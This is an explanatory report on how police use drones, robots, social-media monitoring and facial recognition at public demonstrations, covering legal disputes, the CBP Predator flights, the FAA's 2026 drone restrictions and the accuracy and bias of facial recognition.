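# Police robots, drones and AI surveillance at public demonstrations

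## What do robots, drones and AI tools do at a demonstration?

Police and other security agencies use drones, robots, facial recognition and software that scans social media to prepare for demonstrations, watch them and investigate them afterwards. A demonstration, or protest, is a public gathering to express a view, such as a march, rally, sit-in or vigil. Most of these tools were first used for other jobs, such as bomb disposal, emergency calls and marketing, and people still steer or supervise nearly all of them.

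This section uses an imagined march to put the tools in order. A coalition calls people into the centre of a large city on a Saturday in spring, and 20,000 come. The police practices come from several American and British agencies, and the rules differ from place to place.

### Before the march

Police analysts find a demonstration's date and route in the organisers' online posts. *Social Media Monitoring*, a guide from the US digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes how officers search public posts for group names, keywords and hashtags, sometimes from a fake account, to learn who is behind an event and when people will gather. Commercial software does the same across far more posts than an analyst could read. The *Managing Threats Project Report*, by British university researchers, found that police filter posts for "threat words" such as "flares" and "knife", estimate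 turnout, and try to identify organisers and influencers.

At this stage, AI is used to analyze text. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, bought a five-year contract for software from the analytics firm Zignal Labs. According to Techreport, the software uses AI to scan social media and delivers selected posts as a feed, and PR firms and political campaigns were its first users. Predictive tools go further and estimate where unrest will occur, or which people or posts are a threat.

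People make the choices around the software. An analyst picks the search terms and judges whether a line about burning the place down is a plan or a song lyric. EFF warns that police have got this wrong. A commander then decides how many officers to deploy.

Online monitoring also leaves police with records of demonstrations, whatever they then decide to do. The Brennan Center (2026), a US law and policy institute, obtained more than 1,000 pages of Boston police documents after a records request that it first made in 2020. Analysts at the city's police intelligence centre run broad searches for demonstrations with even a thin connection to Boston. They use online aliases, need not formally document their continuing use of an alias, and keep no central audit trail. Under those rules, the organisers of the imagined march could be in a police report before the march begins, and an outsider would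 struggle to find out who had read it. The Brennan Center's *Documents Reveal LAPD Collected Millions of Tweets from Users Nationwide* showed that Los Angeles police collected millions of tweets from across the country while trying out one monitoring tool in October and November 2020, and that a disproportionate share of them were about protests.

### During the march

When someone phones the police about a fight in the crowd, police can launch a drone from a fixed station, such as one on a rooftop, often with a remote pilot who cannot see the aircraft. Police call this model "drone as first responder". *Drone as First Responder*, a brief from CJTTEC, a test centre of the US National Institute of Justice, describes the steps: staff decide whether the call merits a flight, send the drone, pass what they see to officers on the ground, bring the drone back and file the record. The brief distinguishes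 this model from the older one, in which an officer at the scene flies a drone out of a patrol car. Police can use either model at a march.

Drone flights vary in how much is automated. A pilot may fly by hand, as on most flights in Miami Beach, or software may navigate to the address. In the most automated version, a sensor such as a gunshot detector triggers the launch. EFF reported in July 2026 that automation lets one operator run several drones at once, and that more than 1,000 US public safety agencies had received the federal waivers that allow such programmes, though not all had started one. Object tracking can also be automated. *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* (Ludwig, 2026) described drones that can follow a single vehicle across a city. A person still decides where to point the camera over a crowd, whom to zoom in on and whether to send officers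 in.

The video usually goes into a police evidence system. Los Angeles police made their first-responder drone unit permanent in August 2026. LAPD's *Drone as First Responder* explains that the camera starts recording when the drone reaches the location or person of interest and stops when the police interaction ends. It adds that officers have no interest in recording people who are not committing a crime or under investigation for one. Officers can easily avoid recording such people at a burglary, but at a march, a camera that records a fight also records everyone around it. EFF points out that police can store, share and analyse the footage like any other video.

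Later someone notices an abandoned rucksack beside the stage, and the bomb squad sends in a robot. Officers steer nearly all police robots by remote control, even those that balance or climb stairs by themselves. The best known is Spot, a four-legged robot about the size of a German Shepherd, made by the American company Boston Dynamics. Its operator guides it with a tablet and watches live video from its cameras, while other sensors handle navigation and mapping. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the US and Canada use it, according to company figures in Governing's *Police 'Robot Dogs' Raise Concerns as More Departments Adopt Them* (2025). The officer with the tablet decides whether to approach the bag, and colleagues decide whether to clear the square. Afterwards, the police have the video and any sensor readings that they choose to save. Some robots patrol on their own, such as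 the wheeled ones that the firm Knightscope sells for parks and car parks, according to EFF's *Drones and Robots*.

### Putting names to faces

Facial recognition puts names to faces in a crowd, which drones and robots don't do by themselves. The software converts an image of a face into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and compares it with other templates to produce a similarity score. In live use, somebody has to set the threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. Lowering the threshold finds more wanted people but also wrongly flags more of the others. These definitions follow the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the professional standard for police in England and Wales. The stored images that the software searches are called the gallery, or the "reference image database" in the College's terminology.

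Police can use this at a march in three ways.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people police have told the system to look for. If the similarity score between a marcher's face and one on the list passes a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the images and decides whether to approach. The false alert rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system wrongly flags. The College of Policing illustrates the term with a rate of one in 1,000, which would produce about 20 wrong alerts at a march of 20,000, though real rates depend on the system and its settings. The UK Home Office states in *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that British systems immediately delete the biometric data of people who do not match, and that police destroy the watchlist after each operation.

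An officer using mobile facial recognition photographs one person with a phone app and searches a gallery of images on the spot, without needing a van. Police in South Wales and Gwent use such an app when they cannot identify someone. The largest known American example is Mobile Fortify, an app of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of ICE. ICE manuals that 404 Media obtained for *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* show that a search can return a name, a date of birth, a nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026) bases its larger image count on federal records and reports that agents pulled images while detaining both American protesters and suspected undocumented immigrants.

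The records kept after such a scan are very different from those in the British case. According to an internal DHS document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, people cannot decline a scan, and the department stores the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* quotes department paperwork showing that the 15-year period also applies to photographs that match nobody.

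In retrospective facial recognition, police search stored images, such as footage of a march, against a gallery of photographs after the event. For example, an investigator might run a still of a man throwing a bottle against custody photographs. The search returns a list of candidates with similarity scores, rather than one certain name, according to *Types of FRT* by INCLO, an international network of civil-liberties organisations. In Britain, a trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigator, who has to weigh the other evidence. Police there run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the national database. The source image can come from a street camera, a doorbell, a bystander's phone or a social media post, so police can use this method even if they had no camera at the march.

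Much depends on a person checking the AI's output, and that check can fail. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by a man police had jailed over a cheque fraud. He alleges that the detective relied on a face match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

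By the end of the week, the police may hold posts, drone video and a few candidate names from one march, and they will pass some of it to other agencies. American "fusion centres" share information between local, state and federal agencies. EFF reports that one in Texas monitored protests and an online Juneteenth celebration, then sent other agencies the organisers' names, their social media details and attendance numbers.

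### Why a crowd of demonstrators is a special case

Police use a drone at a burglary call to look for a suspect, but most of the people a drone films at a march are doing something the law protects. Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most states, guarantees the right of peaceful assembly. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, wrote in *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* (2020) that authorities should presume an assembly is peaceful and should not attribute isolated violence by some participants to the others.

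The data support that presumption, at least for recent American protests. ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence and protest, counted more than 2,400 "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump on 28 March 2026 and classed over 99% of them as peaceful in its *United States and Canada Overview* (2026). New York police reported more than 100,000 marchers and no protest-related arrests at the previous round in October 2025, according to Axios' *Major U.S. cities see no arrests at "No Kings" protests* (2025).

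Anonymity helps protect these people. Hardly anyone who sees a marcher can name her, so her employer, her government or her neighbours need never know that she went. The Committee holds that authorities should allow participants to stay anonymous unless their conduct gives reasonable grounds for arrest or there is some similarly compelling reason. It also says that people do not give up their privacy by gathering in public, and mentions facial recognition as a way of violating it. The worry is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or assembly because they fear that someone is watching or recording them.

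The police also have a serious case, based partly on the same document. States must protect marchers from counter-demonstrators and other attackers, and the Committee accepts that surveillance can help to detect threats of violence. On that day in March, armed men with neo-Nazi patches gathered across the street from a protest in Rib Mountain, Wisconsin. In Los Angeles, a group that had broken away from a crowd of over 100,000 threw rocks and chunks of concrete at officers, who made at least 66 arrests. Police can argue that finding the person who threw the concrete is fairer than dispersing everybody, and British forces identified 127 suspects by retrospective search after the serious disorder of August 2024. This argument is stronger for retrospective search, which can be confined to the thrower's face, than for live systems, which have to scan everyone who walks past.

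The other arguments for these tools are safety and staffing. Boston Dynamics' *Government & Public Safety* page presents its Spot robot as a way to investigate a hazard without sending a person near it, which is hard to object to when the hazard is a suspicious bag. Drones may let a department manage with fewer officers, and CJTTEC cites a survey of about 180 US agencies whose combined force fell from 83,497 officers in January 2020 to 79,464 three years later. But the evidence for drones comes mainly from emergency calls. In Brookhaven, Georgia, drones reached calls in 70 seconds on average, which helps when no officer is there yet. That speed matters less at an announced march, where police have known the route for days and are already standing along it.

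Three kinds of limits apply to all of these tools. Constitutional, human rights and data-protection laws govern what police may do with a tool once they have it. Purchasing rules apply earlier. In California, for example, a statute known as AB 481 requires police to give public notice and adopt a policy before they acquire drones. Companies also set usage policies that prohibit certain uses of their products. Twitter's policy barred software developers from monitoring protests, but The Intercept reported that Dataminr, a firm with privileged access to Twitter's data, still relayed posts about the George Floyd protests to police.

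## How have police used drones over demonstrations?

The best-documented drone flights over American demonstrations are federal. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has flown Predator drones over at least three sets of protests since 2016. Hobbyists spotted two of those deployments through flight-tracking software and air traffic radio, and the agency confirmed both when reporters asked. Small police drones are harder for outsiders to track, so most public information about them comes from the departments that fly them.

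### From launch pad to archive

An American police drone pilot normally needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and must keep the drone in sight. "Drone as first responder" programmes, which fly to calls from a fixed station, therefore need an FAA waiver to go beyond the pilot's sight, and further approval to go above 200 feet, because a drone could hit a plane. Campbell, California, announced in October 2024 that its police held the first approval to fly this way at night, using radar to detect other aircraft, according to EFF. With that approval, a pilot at a desk could fly a drone over an evening vigil.

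Police drones can carry other sensors besides video cameras. Las Vegas police reported finding a missing child with a thermal camera, which shows body heat in the dark. Flock Safety, which sells first-responder drones, often fits them with licence plate readers that also record a car's make, colour and details such as bumper stickers. Some drones carry microphones that can tell a gunshot from a car crash. EFF researcher Beryl Lipton told Karp for *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?* (2026) that British vendors were considering cell-site simulators, devices that trick nearby phones into connecting to them. At a march, a simulator could collect identifiers from the phones of people who had covered their faces.

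Agencies differ on when their drones start recording and how long they keep the footage. Los Angeles police say that their cameras start recording on arrival. Lipton says that first-responder drones record along the whole flight path, which would include any march they crossed on the way to something else. Minnesota law requires police to delete drone video within seven days unless it belongs to an active investigation. Flock says it keeps its data for 30 days, but customers can have that period changed. CBP's policy in 2020 was to delete footage after five years.

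### What the camera can make out

How much detail a camera shows depends on both distance and zoom. The width of the scene is twice the distance times the tangent of half the lens's angle of view, and the camera spreads a fixed number of pixels across that width.

Suppose a drone films a march from 60 metres (about 200 feet) away with a 4K camera, which records 3,840 pixels across. With a 70-degree view, the picture covers 84 metres of street, and a face 15 centimetres wide is about seven pixels across. Police can estimate the size of the crowd and follow its movement, but they can't recognise anybody's face. If the pilot zooms in to a 5-degree view, the picture covers about five metres and the same face is about 110 pixels across. A camera directly overhead mostly films the tops of people's heads, so a pilot who wants faces has to film from the side, and from farther away. At 120 metres,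 the same zoom leaves the face about 55 pixels across.

For a small drone, zoom matters more than height. A Predator at 20,000 feet is about a hundred times farther from the crowd, so its lens would have to narrow to roughly a twentieth of a degree to give a face those 110 pixels. CBP told the defence news site TWZ, for its article *Department Of Homeland Security Predator B Drones Are Orbiting Over Los Angeles*, that the on-board cameras cannot identify a person or read a number plate, but can make out clothing colour, a backpack and in some cases an openly carried weapon. CBP also said the unit flying the drones has no facial recognition software. The arithmetic makes what CBP says about faces plausible, though the claim is the agency's own account of its equipment.

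Police can follow someone without seeing their face. The Predators can track scores of people within 15 nautical miles, according to *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance*, a palabra article co-published with the Los Angeles Times. If an operator follows someone in a red jacket from the square to a parked car, one officer or plate reader there is enough to get a name. Footage of a crowd becomes a record of individuals when someone zooms in, follows one person or matches the video with another source. Police can do that matching weeks later if the video is stored. People on the ground rarely notice this surveillance. EFF points to leaked San Francisco police footage in which drones watched uninvolved people for minutes at a time.

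Aerial surveillance can also monitor a crowd without following individuals. During the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, crewed military surveillance planes flew over several gatherings. The Air Force's own inspector general found that the planes had collected information on crowd size, crowd movement and fires without monitoring individuals, according to OPB's *Pentagon* (2020).

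### The Predator flights

CBP has about eight Predator B drones, all unarmed. The US military calls the same model the MQ-9 Reaper. CBP bought them to search the border for smugglers and migrants, and has lent them to other agencies for jobs such as watching forest fires.

Minneapolis was the first case to draw wide attention. On 29 May 2020, four days after Floyd's death and the day after protesters burned a police station, a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) Predator drone from Grand Forks, North Dakota, circled the city for nearly two hours. Paladino's *Millions Turn Out to Protest and the Government Watches from Above* (2020), written for the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reports that it flew in a rough hexagon at 20,000 feet, nearly invisible from the street. In a statement to the news site Recode, reprinted by the Tenth Amendment Center (2020), CBP said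 that federal law enforcement partners, which it didn't name, had requested the drone to provide live video "to aid in situational awareness". Democrats on the House homeland security committee asked for the paperwork, according to Government Technology's *Predator Drone over Minneapolis Stokes Surveillance Fears*. WRAL's *Customs and Border Protection drone flew over Minneapolis to provide live video* quotes a CBP spokesperson as saying that the agency sent the drone home after learning, some time after it arrived, that it was no longer needed.

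CBP had already confirmed to The Intercept that it used a Predator drone to watch the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016 and 2017, according to POGO. DHS had warned internally that it needed controls to anonymise, destroy or safeguard surveillance data. Nearly three years later, the DHS inspector general found that CBP "has not ensured effective safeguards for surveillance information".

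The next known case came five years later, during protests in Los Angeles in early June 2025. Thousands of people protested against raids by the immigration agency ICE, and some of the protests turned violent. On 8 June, hobbyists noticed aircraft flying hexagons over the city. In air traffic control recordings, two "Q-9s" with the callsigns TROY 701 and TROY 703 passed each other over Yuma, Arizona, as one relieved the other. The aircraft had flown that weekend without showing a callsign on public trackers, which made them harder to identify, according to 404 Media's *CBP Confirms It Is Flying Predator Drones Above Los Angeles*. CBP then acknowledged the flights. People tracking the aircraft told palabra that the Predators kept flying over the city for at least four more days. DHS did not directly answer questions about those later flights.

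CBP told TWZ that its flights had two purposes, aerial support for the operations of ICE and other federal agencies and "officer safety surveillance when requested by officers". It also said its air unit "is not engaged in the surveillance of First Amendment activities", meaning speech and assembly that the US Constitution protects. Both statements can be true if surveillance is defined by its purpose, but a camera used to protect officers at a protest also films the protest.

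DHS weakened the denial on 10 June by posting a video on X with the caption "WATCH: DHS drone footage of LA rioters". It showed burning vehicles and protesters facing police, but it is unclear whether a Predator shot it. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025), five senators argued that the post appeared to break DHS's 2013 privacy rules, under which only authorised staff with a need to know may see video from CBP aircraft. The senators accepted that extraordinary circumstances could justify flights over protests. They asked who had requested these flights, whether DHS had identified anyone from the footage, whether it was building a database of protesters, and whether it had flown over other protests since January 2025.

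US officials told palabra that the Los Angeles flights departed from a government policy of keeping Predators away from demonstrations to avoid appearing to spy on protected activity. Given Dakota Access and Minneapolis, that policy can't have been absolute. Los Angeles still looks like a larger commitment than Minneapolis, with two aircraft working in relays over several days instead of one for a couple of hours. CBP drones had already flown in support of ICE about 50 times in the year to March 2025, according to logs that 404 Media obtained for *CBP Flew Drones to Help ICE 50 Times in Last Year*.

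Representative Jimmy Gómez, a Los Angeles Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2025 to restrict federal drone flights over demonstrators. The city council unanimously endorsed it in September, while it was in committee. Adam Isaacson of the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group, expects the drones to be available for more flights over demonstrations because fewer people are crossing the border and "there's just not that much to monitor" there.

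### What local police film, and who gets to see it

Local police have filmed demonstrations too. In Louisville, Kentucky, in 2020, police drones recorded officers firing pepper balls at protesters. The local public radio station reported on the footage, and *Brief of American Civil Liberties Union Foundation* (2026), a court filing, cites the story. Police video can therefore be evidence of what officers did as well as marchers, if someone outside the department sees it.

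Chula Vista, California, launched the first American first-responder drone programme in 2018. Arturo Castañares, a newspaper publisher, asked for video from the flights, and the city refused, saying all of it was investigative material. He sued in 2021. His lawyer argued that police launch these drones before they know whether there is anything to investigate. Karp reports that a trial court sided with the city, an appeal court overturned that ruling, and the state's supreme court declined to take the case. California police can therefore no longer count on a blanket exemption. Some departments also publish each flight's path and reason online, so a march's organisers could learn that a drone had been overhead.

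### Counting waivers, agencies and programmes

The number of American police forces that could fly a first-responder drone over a crowd has grown quickly, but reports often confuse permission to fly with actual flights.

An FAA representative told EFF that the agency had granted 976 waivers for first-responder programmes between 2018 and April 2025. The agency then simplified the process and approved another 410 in two months. Karp gives a total of about 1,400 by that point, which is consistent with these figures.

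EFF's count of more than 1,000 agencies covers waivers approved between April 2025 and February 2026 and comes from records it obtained under the US Freedom of Information Act. Each entry has an approval date and an expiry date, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. Most of the agencies are police forces, Ludwig notes, but some are fire departments. Adding the 976 earlier waivers to this count would not produce a meaningful total, because waivers expire and the same department may appear in both.

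Nobody publishes a list of active police drone programmes. Charles Werner, a retired fire chief who founded the advocacy group DRONERESPONDERS, estimated that about 50 agencies launched one between 2018 and 2024, according to moiz8news' *Police across the country are embracing a new first responder* (2025). The number must be higher now. Flock alone had contracts with 85 police departments by February 2026, though a signed contract doesn't prove that a department is flying drones.

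An older and larger figure may matter more for demonstrations. DroneXL (2024) reported that EFF had identified roughly 1,500 police departments with drones of any kind by June 2024. An officer beside an announced march can keep a drone within sight, which requires no such waiver. Waivers make more difference at unannounced protests, because an operator watching several calls can keep one camera on the protest with little extra effort.

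The FAA presents the faster approvals as a public safety measure. Its *Drone Debrief* quotes Kaz Daughtry, then a senior New York police official, saying that drones gave officers the exact location of intruders, whom they then arrested. Residents in several places have opposed police drones. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) describes routine local hearings turning into fights over neighbourhood surveillance. In Minneapolis, nearly 50 people signed up to speak against a proposed police drone programme in July 2026, a few months after a huge federal immigration operation in the city. *Minneapolis police drone debate draws packed crowds concerned about privacy* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes one of them objecting to "military-grade drone tech" in "already over-surveilled neighborhoods".

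Some critics worry that police drones might eventually carry weapons. Guariglia warned on EFF's behalf in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (June 2026) that lawmakers had little time left to rein in armed police drones and robots, and that substantial regulation was lacking. A surveillance drone can differ little from an armed one. CBP flies the Predator without weapons, but the military has used the same model to drop laser-guided bombs in Afghanistan.

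### When the government grounded news drones

Demonstrators and journalists also fly drones, and their footage can show how officers behave. For three months in early 2026, the US government made these flights legally risky wherever immigration agents might be.

On 16 January 2026 the FAA banned all drones from flying within 3,000 feet horizontally, and 1,000 feet vertically, of DHS "facilities and mobile assets", including ground vehicles. Earlier notices had covered moving vehicles of the defence and energy departments, and the most recent of them had only advised pilots to keep away. Pilots who broke the new rule risked criminal charges, civil penalties and the loss of their licences, and the government could seize or destroy a drone it judged a credible threat. The full text of the notice is attached to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Petition for Review of an Order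 of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2026).

A no-fly circle of about one square mile therefore moved with each DHS vehicle. Immigration agents often use unmarked and rented cars, so a pilot flying over a march could not know whether one was nearby. A group of news organisations that included the New York Times and the Washington Post protested to the FAA on 28 January. In the News Media Coalition's *NOTAM No. 6/4375, Restriction of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) operations* (2026), they noted that the ban was due to last until October 2027 and that the FAA had named no hazard that justified it. In the notice, the FAA invited pilots with an overriding public interest, such as law enforcement, to arrange flights in advance, but the coalition's lawyers called and emailed the agency several times and could not find anyone to arrange one with.

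Rob Levine, a Minneapolis photojournalist, was among the pilots who stopped flying. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Photojournalist challenges FAA's ban on drone flights near DHS vehicles* reproduces his aerial photograph of a large march against ICE in December 2025. On 16 March 2026, he asked the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to strike down the ban. His lawyers argued that the FAA had acted arbitrarily and beyond its legal powers, that the rule was too vague to obey, and that it violated the First Amendment as applied to newsgathering. On 10 April, they filed an emergency motion to suspend it.

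Five days later the FAA replaced the ban with its *National Security Advisory for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operations* (2026), which contains no prohibition or penalties. It advises pilots to avoid the vehicles of four departments, now including the Department of Justice, and warns that agencies may still disable or destroy a drone they consider a credible threat. Journalists flying drones over a march still can't tell which cars belong to DHS, but they no longer risk prosecution for flying near one by mistake.

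Levine called the change "a big win" but continued his case. The ACLU, EFF and two photographers' associations filed a brief supporting him on 4 September. They argue that the FAA can still punish flights made between January and April and could bring the ban back at any time, since it issued the original based on one email chain over two days.

The dispute is partly about motive. In a declaration written months afterwards, an FAA employee said the rule was meant to keep drone operators safe. The ACLU replies that the rule instead exposed operators to having their drones shot down, and that existing law already penalised anyone who interfered with officers. It suspects that the real aim was to stop people filming immigration raids. In an earlier case, recordings obtained by the Associated Press in 2014 showed that the FAA had worked with local police to close 37 square miles of airspace over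 Ferguson, Missouri, during protests against police brutality, "to keep the media out". The evidence of such a motive in 2026 is circumstantial. The FAA attributes the ban to conversations with "the leadership team" that are missing from its record of the decision.

Levine may not need to prove that the FAA meant to suppress filming. If the court finds that motive, it will apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free speech law. If it accepts the safety explanation, the government must still show that the ban restricted speech no more than safety required, under the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). That is hard to show for a moving, invisible no-fly zone around every DHS car in the country. According to the brief, FAA officials described the notice as "ambiguous". The court had not scheduled oral argument when the ACLU filed, and on 21 September Cope's *D.C.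 Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction* (2026) was still urging the judges to throw the restriction out.

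## How reliably can facial recognition pick a person out of a crowd?

In the best published street tests, live facial recognition identified about nine in ten people on its watchlist who walked past, and wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 other passers-by. At a large march, police could still get more wrong alerts than right ones, because hardly anybody in the crowd is on the list. Searches of stored photographs are very accurate when the picture is sharp and the person is in the database, but police at a demonstration can't count on either.

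### From a face to an alert

The software finds a face in the picture and straightens it, and a neural network converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. The closer two templates are, the higher their similarity score, and a live system alerts an officer when the score passes a set threshold.

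Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of facial recognition software, treats the threshold as a policy choice in his talk *Face Recognition* (2026). One policy is to report only faces that score above the threshold. Another is to set no threshold and give an investigator a ranked list of the closest faces in the gallery, however weak the resemblance.

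No threshold avoids every error, because the scores of true matches and of strangers overlap. A blurred shot of a wanted man may score lower against his custody photograph than a sharp shot of a stranger who looks like him. A threshold low enough to flag the wanted man would then flag the stranger too, and one high enough to exclude the stranger would miss the wanted man.

### Fifty thousand marchers

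Suppose 50,000 people walk past the cameras and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system has a 90% chance of spotting each listed person and wrongly flags one in 6,000 of the others. It will produce 18 true alerts (20 × 0.9) and about eight false ones (49,980 ÷ 6,000), so about two-thirds of the alerts are right. If only two listed people turn up, the same system produces about two true alerts and still about eight false ones, so fewer than one alert in five is right.

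In general:

share of alerts that are right = (W × h) ÷ (W × h + (C − W) × f)

Here C is the size of the crowd, W is the number of listed people in it, h is the chance of spotting each of them and f is the false alert rate. With the figures above, half of the alerts are correct when about nine listed people are present. Police can't know W in advance, and it may be close to zero at a peaceful march.

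The size of the crowd and the number of listed people are invented, but the two rates are close to published ones. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, measured a detection rate of 89% and a false alert rate of one in 6,000 for the software that London's Metropolitan Police used, assuming a watchlist of 10,000 images. The length of the list matters because the software compares every passer-by with every image on it. With 1,000 images, the estimated false alert rate fell to one in 60,000. At that rate, the march with two listed people would produce about two true alerts and, on average, fewer than one false one. Shortening the list therefore reduces false alerts without making anyone left on it harder to find.

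The other way is to raise the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives results for a newer product at several thresholds, with a watchlist of 18,000. The last three columns of the table below apply those rates to the march with 20 listed people.

| Threshold | Listed people spotted | False alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share right |
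|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 19 | 60 | 24% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 18 | 26 | 41% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 18 | 9 | 67% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 17 | 2 or 3 | 87% |

Raising the match threshold from 45 to 60 would make the police miss one or two more of the 20 listed people but spare nearly 60 marchers a false alert. That looks like a good trade-off, at least if missing one wanted person isn't a disaster. The College of Policing's looser guidance suggests a false alert rate below one in 1,000 in most operations, which would permit up to 50 false alerts at this march.

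### How far to trust the street figures

Mansfield works at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. For the 2023 study, the laboratory sent 405 volunteers, mostly film extras with some police cadets, through the crowds at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in July and August 2022. They walked past the cameras about 4,000 times. The laboratory later compared the saved video with some 178,000 custody images, far more than police use, to produce enough errors to count. It then estimated how many false alerts a list of realistic length would produce.

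The 2026 evaluation tested Corsight's software on the same video. The two studies found similar results for two different products, but both used footage of the same volunteers on the same streets and sunny days.

Even with the oversized list, Corsight's software produced only seven false alerts at threshold 55, all set off by three volunteers. That is a rate of one in 5,700, but the laboratory's standard error is nearly as large as the rate itself. One standard error either way gives a range from about one in 25,000 to one in 3,300, or between two and 15 false alerts at the imagined march.

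The 90% figure is probably too high for a march. Mansfield found that the software spotted 91% of volunteers when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the cameras, and 85% when there were more. On the busiest day it spotted 91% of the taller volunteers but only 77% of those under 170 centimetres, probably because other people blocked the view. If 50,000 marchers pass one point in three hours, about 280 pass each minute, four times the rate above which performance dropped.

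The volunteers were also told to walk through the area the cameras covered and not to look down at their phones. Their watchlist photographs were at most a day or two old, whereas a custody photograph may be years old.

### Searching a gallery of 200 million

Suppose police photograph someone and search for them in a huge gallery that doesn't include them. Let f now be the false match rate per comparison. Each comparison has a 1 − f chance of correctly finding no match, so the chance that all N comparisons do so is (1 − f)^N. The chance that the person gets at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

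If the false match rate per comparison, f, is one in 100 million and the gallery holds 200 million images, about 86% of people who aren't in the gallery will get at least one false match. Two hundred million is the gallery size first reported for Mobile Fortify, the app used by US immigration agents. The value of f is illustrative, and the app's real rate may be better or worse. The Corsight test had a similar rate, with seven false alerts from 3,988 walks past a list of 180,000 images, or about one per 100 million pairings of a walker with an image.

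A higher threshold lowers f. When f is one in a billion, the chance of a false match falls to 18%, and at one in ten billion it falls to 2%. But a higher threshold makes the software miss more people who are in the gallery. If police set no threshold, the software always returns a list of candidates, and every name on it is wrong if the person isn't in the gallery.

The formula assumes that a search is a series of separate comparisons, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some search algorithms don't work that way, so only a direct test can show how they behave. It also assumes that all strangers look equally different from one another, while real galleries contain relatives. Grother points out that twins, triplets and larger sets made up 3.2% of American births in 2022, and algorithms regularly score identical twins as the same person.

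Facial recognition software performs well in NIST's tests when the conditions suit it. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes the 2018 round, in which the main dataset held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, mostly well-controlled portraits. By July 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found at a fixed false positive rate, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The newest results came out in August 2026, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-based vendor, announced that it had come first in every type of police-photograph search, including one against 12 million people. It also reported cutting its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since 2025.

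Grother added his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million and used ten algorithms to search it with later photographs of himself. They ranked him first with a high score even from a 2014 picture with his head turned 90 degrees, though they failed on a few photographs. He concludes that a search with a leading recent algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old and the new image isn't too poor. Police with a still of an unknown bottle-thrower can judge the image's quality, but they can't know whether he is in the database until they have identified him.

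### Who gets the false matches

False matches are more common for some people than for others. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that British police forces then used to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory compared good-quality photographs of volunteers with about 180,000 images. When those images included the person and no minimum match score was set, the software ranked the right image first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

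When the software searched for volunteers who weren't in the gallery, a threshold of 0.8 produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false matches, but the software then reported only 92% of correct matches, down from 99%.

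In a retrospective search, a false match usually harms the person in the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched if police searches had the same demographic mix as arrests. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests in its figures, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would be 9% of the wrong faces at the top of the results. The true share may well be lower, because the test gallery, unlike a real custody database, held equal numbers of images from six groups.

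Police forces complained that a more accurate version of the software gave them fewer potential suspects, and they successfully lobbied to keep the looser, biased one, Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. According to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the police are confident that training and working practices protect the public from the bias. The department asked the police inspectorate to check. Cognitec replied, in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that the police were using an old version and that later ones had greatly reduced the problem.

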